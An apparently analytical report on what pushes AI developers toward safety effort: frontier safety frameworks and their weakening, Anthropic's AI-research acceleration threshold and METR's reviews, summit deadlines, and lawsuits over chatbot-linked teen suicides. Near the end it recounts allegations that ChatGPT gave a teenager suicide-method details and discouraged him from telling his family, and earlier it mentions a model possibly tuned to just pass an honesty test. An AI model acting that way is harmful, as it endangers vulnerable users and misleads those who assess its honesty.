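Outside pressure still contributed. Anthropic had published its policy, so releasing Opus 4 without the protections would have let critics accuse it of breaking its word. In the model from the first section, the policy raised B, what the developer would lose from harm, while the new tests raised r, the estimated danger. Some of the work also came before the tests, since Anthropic's researchers published their paper on the classifiers in January 2025, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The test results therefore explain why Anthropic used the classifiers on a commercial product, but not why it invented them.

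### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Eight weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, its first model with a High rating for biology. This version of the chatbot can browse the web and run programs on its own. As in Anthropic's case, the evidence was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, used automatic monitors to check conversations about biology, and set up procedures for suspending users who sought forbidden help. These measures required computing power for the monitors and staff time to review suspicious accounts.

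Anthropic's announcement in May could explain the timing, because OpenAI would have looked careless if it had released a comparable model without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI had been reporting a rising risk for months. In February it judged that deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", as METR noted. In June OpenAI warned publicly that it expected its coming models to reach the High level.

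OpenAI made its February judgement before Anthropic's announcement, so imitation cannot explain the original concern, though it could explain why OpenAI was willing to apply the rating in July without firm proof. This case is also somewhat weaker than Anthropic's because OpenAI replaced its framework in April, and a developer that can rewrite a threshold has some control over when a model crosses it.

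### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview than it had with Opus 4. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The margin of error ran from 8.5 to 55 hours because METR had too few tasks long enough to find the model's limit.

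Anthropic had a more specific concern because, in its own tests, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In April the company announced that it would not offer the model to the general public, giving up whatever it could have earned from a general release. It instead gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

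Public events before the launch offer only a weak alternative explanation. A draft of the announcement leaked in late March and drew attention to the model's hacking abilities, but the draft already contained a plan to give access first to organisations that defend software. Commercial motives are harder to dismiss. Large models are expensive to run, and a small launch suits a company that is short of chips. Exclusive access can also be good publicity. These motives could explain a limited launch of almost any new model, but they explain less well why Anthropic chose customers who could fix security flaws.

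Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. A risk estimate can therefore lead to costly effort even when no policy threshold requires it. Outsiders also could not have used the policy to predict the decision or to hold Anthropic to it.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had weakened that policy less than two months earlier. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the previous version's commitment to pause development if a model crossed a threshold and adequate safeguards were not ready.

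Gallagher's 2026 article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and sets out the reasons people at Anthropic gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Time magazine that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

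The earlier example shows how a strict rule could create such pressure and distort the risk estimate meant to trigger it. If safeguards cost 5 and prevent a loss of 50, a developer should use them once it sees a 10% chance that its model is over the threshold. If crossing the threshold also forces a pause that costs another 35, the total cost is 40, and the developer benefits from reporting that the model is over the threshold only if the chance exceeds 80%. At 30%, the developer would be willing to add the safeguards, but the pause gives it a reason to report that the model is still below the threshold.

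Kaplan's reason concerns what a developer would lose by acting on its risk estimate, not whether the estimate is honest. It also matches the refusal to slow down alone that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's October filing.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the retreat in July 2024. They argued that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who fund enormous training runs will not accept commitments that reduce their returns. Gallagher took the rewrite as confirmation, and blamed it more on the requirements applying only to Anthropic than on the requirements themselves. Gallagher also criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's law on frontier AI, which meant the more detailed promises were not covered by the law.

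Karnofsky and the critics agree that the pause commitment came under commercial pressure, but they disagree about whether it was worth keeping. Removing the penalty for admitting bad test results may help if the main danger is that developers will play them down. But if the main danger is that developers will admit the results and carry on, the rewrite removed the most important part of the policy. The limits on Mythos Preview show that Anthropic was still willing to make large sacrifices for safety after February, but it now did so at its own discretion. The policy also kept changing, reaching version 3.4 by July 8.

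### Thresholds that other developers avoided

Gallagher described cases at three other developers in which a threshold or a testing rule did not work as expected. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. Under its framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear. No outside body had the power to settle the question before the release.

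At Google, the dispute was over whether an update required new tests. The company's framework called for them when an update materially increased performance. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its earlier tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said that it had run more. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

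xAI's framework had an unusually exact limit: the company would not release a model that lied more than half of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week after publishing it in August 2025, xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for programming. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. This may reflect real improvement, or xAI may have adjusted the model until it passed. An exact number makes a violation easy to see but also gives a developer a clear target to aim just below.

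The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its cases cannot show how often developers keep their promises. But they do show that a developer can avoid a safeguard without hiding a test result, by narrowing the rule's scope or classifying a new model as an old one.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, published an AI Safety Index grading nine companies. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The previous December, METR had still listed conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies.

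Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter control over AI, so other experts might have graded more generously. Their views matter less for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

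The replies to the index did not dispute that finding. Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, told Axios that the method penalised open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also saw a risk in letting a handful of companies decide privately what is safe for everyone. Four companies, including Mistral and xAI, had not answered the institute's survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, which would make the index itself a form of outside pressure.

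Stelling and colleagues had also found earlier commitments that weakened without clear justification. Their scores, which measured what companies had written down rather than what they did, ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Several developers judged their risks relative to those of competitors. Such a standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it, since each company's less cautious release makes the next one look acceptable. It also mixes outside pressure with developers' own risk estimates, because a developer's response to its own tests depends on what other companies do.

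### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Anthropic has tried to measure how much AI speeds up its own research. These attempts show how hard it can be to make a sound risk estimate, and outsiders have examined them unusually closely.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that rapidly improves AI, because such AI could outrun people's ability to control it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explained that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Either a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. A doubling counts only if AI's contribution to research, rather than more staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate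 further.

The measured speedup depends heavily on which earlier pace is used for comparison. If a score that combines many tests now rises by 19 points a year and used to rise by 10, progress is 1.9 times as fast. But the policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest extended progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. If that was 12 points a year, the ratio is only about 1.6.

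In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used its models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude for the answers to show much about the overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could fully automate it. METR added that the report depended heavily on nonpublic evidence.

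In its next public report, released in August, Anthropic said the acceleration was still less than a factor of two. It expressed less confidence in a private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

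The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers little idea of how close the threshold was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

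METR published a fuller study on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed employees about 15 times, and METR took no payment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the earlier one.

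The main analysis used a combined benchmark score and gave an estimate of 1.9, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The threshold of two is well within these ranges, so the evidence alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would be about 0.7 of the additional 0.9 if the estimate of 1.9 is right.

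Outsiders could not check much of this work. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the removals made the findings harder to check, but reported reaching many of the same conclusions as METR. An earlier review of another part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing.

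The low estimate in August may reflect a wish to look safe, but outsiders with no product to protect made similar errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The difference between Anthropic's public and private wording is therefore better evidence of self-serving presentation than the low estimate is.

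Anthropic's position changed within days of METR's reports. The table below refers to system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of new models.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of two |
| October 26 | Filing for its share sale | It may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
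| November 2 | First amendment to the filing | It may imminently meet the threshold, and has noticed acceleration late before |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model alone does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the filing | It has met the threshold |

Anthropic based its November 10 decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. There is a good argument for this, since benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research that produced it, and a developer that waited for them would add safeguards late. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in 2025, when it prepared ASL-3 protections for a model it had not finished testing. But outsiders could not check the forecast, because Anthropic did not name the future models,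 the acceleration it expected or the date. Some commentators thought that observed progress was already enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.

The dates do not show whether Anthropic's own data or outside pressure led to the announcement. It came five days after METR's study, but Anthropic had warned on November 2 that it might soon meet the threshold. By then METR's staff had been asking questions inside the company for weeks, so their work could have influenced that warning too. Anthropic also had a reason to disclose its conclusion promptly, whatever had led to it, because a company selling shares risks lawsuits if it leaves out important facts.

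The declaration also fits Karnofsky's argument, since Anthropic admitted meeting a threshold after it had removed the automatic pause. Under the current policy, it plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by both employees and AI systems, and study its models' aims more systematically. It also intends to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. On November 10 the company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. In May 2025, by contrast, the safeguards for Opus 4 were in operation on the day the public learned of the risk.

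## Hearings, summits and laws

Governments announce summits and legal deadlines months in advance, so anyone can check whether developers' commitments cluster around those dates. The first publication of a frontier safety framework is the easiest commitment to check, because twelve companies have published one and each chose its own date.

Governments gave AI companies several occasions to make safety commitments. In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

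Legal duties came later. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, and its signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### When the first frameworks appeared

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the twelve frameworks and gives exact dates for half of the first versions. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the months for three of the earliest, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the programming start-up Magic.

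| Date | Government event | First framework | Model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 14, 2023 | | | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
| May 16, 2023 | Altman testifies to US senators | | |
| Jul 11, 2023 | | | Claude 2 (Anthropic) |
| Jul 21, 2023 | White House commitments | | |
| Sep 19, 2023 | | Anthropic | |
| Nov 1–2, 2023 | Bletchley summit | | |
| Nov 6, 2023 | | | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) |
| Dec 18, 2023 | | OpenAI | |
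| May 14, 2024 | | | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) |
| May 17, 2024 | | Google DeepMind | |
| May 21–22, 2024 | Seoul summit | | |
| Jun 17, 2024 | | Naver | |
| Jul 2024 | | Magic | Llama 3.1 (Meta) |
| Dec 2024 | | | Nova (Amazon), o1 (OpenAI), Llama 3.3 (Meta) |
| Feb 3, 2025 | | Meta | |
| Feb 6, 2025 | | G42 | |
| Feb 8, 2025 | | Microsoft | |
| Feb 9, 2025 | | Amazon | |
| Feb 10–11, 2025 | Paris summit | | |
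| Feb 2025, day uncertain | | Cohere, xAI (draft) | |
| Feb 17, 2025 | | NVIDIA | Grok 3 (xAI) |
| Jul 10, 2025 | EU Code of Practice | | |
| Aug 2, 2025 | EU duties begin | | |
| Aug 20, 2025 | | xAI (full version) | |
| Sep 29, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) |
| Jan 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | | |

Seven of the twelve frameworks came out in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. Five companies published in the four weeks before a summit opened: Google DeepMind before Seoul, and Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon before Paris. The four-week periods before the three summits make up about a tenth of the time from September 2023 to December 2025. If the summits had no influence, about one of the twelve frameworks should have appeared in those periods. The count of five may be too low, because Cohere's framework gives only its month of publication,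 and the newsletter Asimov's Addendum (2025) noted on February 12 that xAI's had appeared in the previous few days. NVIDIA published six days after the Paris summit closed.

Model releases explain the publication dates less well. Google DeepMind is the only company in the table that published its framework within four weeks after releasing a model, and that was also four days before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published ten weeks after Claude 2, OpenAI six weeks after GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta eight weeks after Llama 3.3.

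A developer knows what a model can do before releasing it, so a framework published just before a release could also be a response to risk. xAI published its draft framework about a week before it released Grok 3. But Gallagher noted that the draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a company responding to an alarming test would probably have written a more detailed one.

All twelve companies with frameworks signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no framework, and neither had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This comparison doesn't prove that the promise caused the frameworks, since companies that already meant to write one may have been readier to sign. A leap in capabilities across the industry might also have worried every developer at once. OpenAI released the full version of o1, a model that works through problems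 at length before answering, in December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching it the next month. But shared alarm about capabilities would not explain why only signatories published frameworks.

Four more companies signed after the original sixteen, but *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, shows that eight of the twenty had not kept the promise. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen.

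### A request and a deadline

The UK government had tried a looser method before Bletchley. On October 27, 2023, it published 42 recommended safety practices, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored each policy from 0 to 2 on every practice. Anthropic received 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

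All six companies responded on time, but they mostly described things they already did. The government had also asked for a policy on "responsible capability scaling", roughly the same thing as a frontier safety framework, and only Anthropic had published one. Google DeepMind said it was preparing its own. OpenAI had announced a team to write one, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

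OpenAI published its framework seven weeks later, and Google DeepMind took almost seven months. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs in the week before the Paris summit, more than 15 months after the UK's request. Each had released new models in the meantime. A promise with a deadline seems to have led these three companies to publish, which neither a general request nor their own progress had done.

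However, a deadline may only determine when a company releases work it was already doing. Developers asked for some of these rules, or wrote the first versions of them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul commitments to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. In May 2023, Altman urged senators to create an agency to license powerful models, and Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

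This reply fits Google DeepMind well. Its staff were already working on a framework in October 2023, so the company would probably have published one in 2024 without the Seoul summit. The reply doesn't fit xAI, which published an unfinished document to meet the Paris deadline and didn't complete it until August. How well it fits Microsoft, Amazon and Meta is unclear, because nobody outside those companies knows when they began writing their frameworks.

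A developer's support for a rule also doesn't show that the rule changes nothing. The developer may ask for a rule that binds everyone because, without one, it would do less for safety to avoid losing sales to less careful competitors.

### What the laws changed

The large Western developers already had frameworks by the time the EU duties began and California's SB 53 took effect, and no company published its first in the four weeks before either date. The laws' effect is visible in revisions and extra documents. xAI issued a new version of its framework on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. That month, Anthropic published its separate compliance document, in which it promises to list and justify any material change within 30 days. Zhu found that the wording of this promise follows the statute almost exactly.

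According to the Future of Life Institute, five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That timing is doubtful for OpenAI, because the institute's table dates the company's latest framework to April 2025, before either the Code or SB 53 was final. The other four all made changes in the second half of 2025 or later.

Companies in Europe could still choose whether to sign all or part of the Code, because signing is only one way to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The Californian law leaves developers less choice. It also requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. To meet these deadlines, a company needs people who can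 recognise and investigate incidents quickly. This work is less visible than publishing a policy, and the duty to report remains after public attention fades.

The fines are small. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If the law raises safety effort, it is probably because a public finding of a violation would damage a company's reputation, or because company lawyers prefer to avoid any violation.

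### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies that signed the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

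The average company met 53.3% of the indicators, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was about 17%. The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the average can't have been above 20.8%, because only five companies scored at all and none met all three indicators, so together they had at most 10 of the 48 points available to the sixteen companies. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had pointed to one reason a year after the first signatures, when it reported that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models.

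The companies had also promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but only Google and Inflection documented giving such a team enough resources or the authority to act on risks. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made images and sound, averaging 92.2%, partly because those without models that generate images or sound received the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9%.

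This pattern resembles what the pressure explanation predicts, with more effort where outsiders can see it. But some of it comes from the scoring method. A company that guards its weights well and keeps the details secret scores zero, even though secrecy about security can be sensible.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubted that the two extra months explained the difference, since both groups had over 15 months to act. They thought it more likely that the first group's businesses already fit the commitments better. Inflection's result supports this view, because it signed in July but scored 36.7%, below the September average. The other six July signers, which averaged 74.4%, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety.

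Nobody scored the companies before the White House commitments of July 2023, so a high score may reflect what a company was already doing. For example, OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in March 2023, and would have earned that point without the commitments. The commitments may have influenced companies with middling scores the most, but only a comparison over time could show this.

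### What the Seoul deadline produced

The frameworks themselves are the evidence of whether companies kept the Seoul promise. A week after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025) concluded that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of it.

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, who gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%, also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice from its competitors on every criterion. The gap between the best-practice score and the median was widest for governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision, at 75% against 20%. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, although appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough and banks have done it for years.

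Companies have a better excuse for other weaknesses. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet thought of, but nobody knows how to do either well for AI. The governance result is more informative because it suggests that many companies wrote what they needed in order to have a framework by the deadline and left out things they could easily have included.

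Later revisions have not generally fixed this. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, using an AI model for the first round of coding, and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That share is somewhat inflated because Zhu counted changes that made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another as weakenings. Outsiders often could not have noticed the weakenings, which is a more serious problem for the pressure explanation. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the changes that made commitments stricter.

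Outside pressure can't hold a developer to a commitment if outsiders don't know the developer has dropped it. California requires a developer to justify changes to its framework, and the EU Code requires it to submit the new version, but neither requires a list of the changes. Anthropic goes further than either rule requires by publishing a marked-up comparison with each revision of its main policy.

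### Facebook's promise to the Senate

Records of AI safety staff are too thin to show whether hearings lead to hiring, but there are figures for an older case at Facebook. In autumn 2017, US senators were investigating how Russian operatives had used the site to influence American voters. On October 31, Colin Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, told a Senate subcommittee that the company would increase its safety and security staff from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018.

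By its own count, Facebook exceeded this promise, with over 30,000 people in these roles at the end of 2018 and 40,000 in 2021. Many were contractors who reviewed posts, so part of the increase was cheap labour that Facebook could later cut without dismissing its own employees. The hearing was also not the only cause, since Mark Zuckerberg had already announced 3,000 more reviewers that May, after users had broadcast killings and suicides live.

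Smaller teams with more influence over products fared worse. In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, formerly Facebook, had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs over the following months as its profits fell. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had also broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI work. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, and the programme ended that April.

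The 2017 promise therefore led to real hiring for several years. But it covered only total headcount and did not protect the specialists senators had never asked about.

OpenAI made a comparable promise in July 2023, seven weeks after Altman's testimony and two weeks before the White House commitments. It set up the Superalignment team and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. GPT-4 had come out in March, so either pressure or a higher estimate of risk could explain the timing. The promise lasted less than a year. It was also harder to check than the headcount and date Facebook had given senators, because outsiders could not see OpenAI's computing power.

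### The White House Accord of 2026

The most recent government commitment calls for safety staff and outside auditors rather than a document. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

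The companies must therefore create the teams and choose the auditors a month before they know the standards, which may encourage them to rename existing groups. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have had safety teams for years, and Anthropic's framework already provided for outside audits, so for them the deadline may again only set a date for work already under way.

SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, is a better test because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in its July index that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If SpaceX advertises safety jobs between October and December after years of hiring few safety staff, the Accord is the most likely reason. If it has only named a team leader and signed a contract with an auditor by December 31, it will have repeated what xAI did in February 2025 with its placeholder draft.

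### When governments push the other way

Governments also buy AI, and as customers they can make safety limits more expensive to keep. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon refused, Anthropic gave up the contract.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was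 a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

In the model from the first section, the Pentagon raised c, the cost of effort, so a developer guided only by money should have given way. Anthropic's refusal is evidence that its leaders also care about the harm itself, which belongs in D. They may also have expected some reward, since a public stand can attract employees and customers who share the company's views.

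According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped other bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. The institute's reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". No law required the companies to drop the bans, but they wanted the contracts, or at least did not want competitors to have them all.

The same administration has at other times forced caution on developers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, with safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Three months before the Fable 5 order, the White House had recommended overriding state AI laws without replacing them with any federal requirement for safety frameworks. The Accord came three months after the order.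 A developer deciding how many safety staff to employ for the next five years can't infer much from any one of these actions, which gives it a reason to do the minimum to meet each deadline and wait for the next.

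## Lawsuits, press reports and staff who go public

A developer knows the date of a hearing or summit weeks ahead, but may get only a few days' notice of a lawsuit or newspaper investigation. The harm has often happened months earlier, but until it becomes public, the victim's family may not know that an AI system was involved, and the developer has little reason to expect a claim. Publicity raises q, the chance that outsiders hold the developer to account, and can also drive away customers and staff. The developer's quickest defence is usually to change the product that caused the harm.

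### Four harms and what the companies changed

The table shows four cases from 2024 to 2026. The numbers of days run from the public event.

| Developer | Harm | Public event | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Sewell Setzer dies, Feb 28, 2024 | Lawsuit, Oct 22, 2024 | New safeguards, same day | Ban on open-ended chat for minors announced, Oct 29, 2025 (372 days) |
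| OpenAI | Adam Raine dies, Apr 11, 2025 | Lawsuit, Aug 26, 2025 | Plans published, same day | Parental controls, Sep 29, 2025 (34 days); age prediction, Jan 20, 2026 (147 days) |
| Meta | Rules allow romantic chats with children, until Aug 2025 | Reuters report, Aug 14, 2025 | Passages deleted before publication | New limits for teenagers, Aug 29, 2025 (15 days) |
| xAI | Grok makes sexualised images of real people, from late Dec 2025 | Reuters report, Jan 2, 2026 | Image tool on X limited to paying users, Jan 9 (7 days) | Block on such edits for all users, Jan 14 (12 days) |

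Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI 137 days later, alleging that the chatbot had given him details of suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet nobody intervened. If so, the company had evidence of the danger while he was alive, though perhaps no employee had read it.

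On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls within a month. The controls let a parent set hours of use, switch off features and receive an alert if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. On September 16, hours before Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee, Altman announced a system that would estimate users' ages. The system gives users who appear to be under 18 a more restricted chatbot, and adults can prove their age to avoid the restrictions.

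OpenAI said in September that this work was already under way. Three weeks before the lawsuit, it had also announced reminders to take breaks and a more cautious approach to personal questions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) traces those earlier changes to wider criticism of how ChatGPT treated people in distress. So the lawsuit may have sped up the parental controls without being their only cause. The hearing explains the timing of Altman's announcement better than any new risk finding does.

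OpenAI had its own risk estimate. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that meant about 1.2 million people. The company could have made this estimate before anyone sued, but it did not publish it until two months after the lawsuit.

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after becoming attached to one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued 237 days after his death, alleging that the founders had known since their time at Google that the technology was dangerous. The company announced a less suggestive model for minors and a notice after an hour of use. Shortly before the lawsuit, it had added a pop-up directing users who mentioned suicide to a helpline.

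Those measures left the main product intact. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors a year later, after more families had sued, a judge had let Garcia's case proceed and Garcia had testified at the same Senate hearing as Raine's father. In announcing the ban, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Companies rarely credit outside pressure so directly. By Character.AI's own account, minors made up less than 10% of its users, which limited the business it could lose from the ban.

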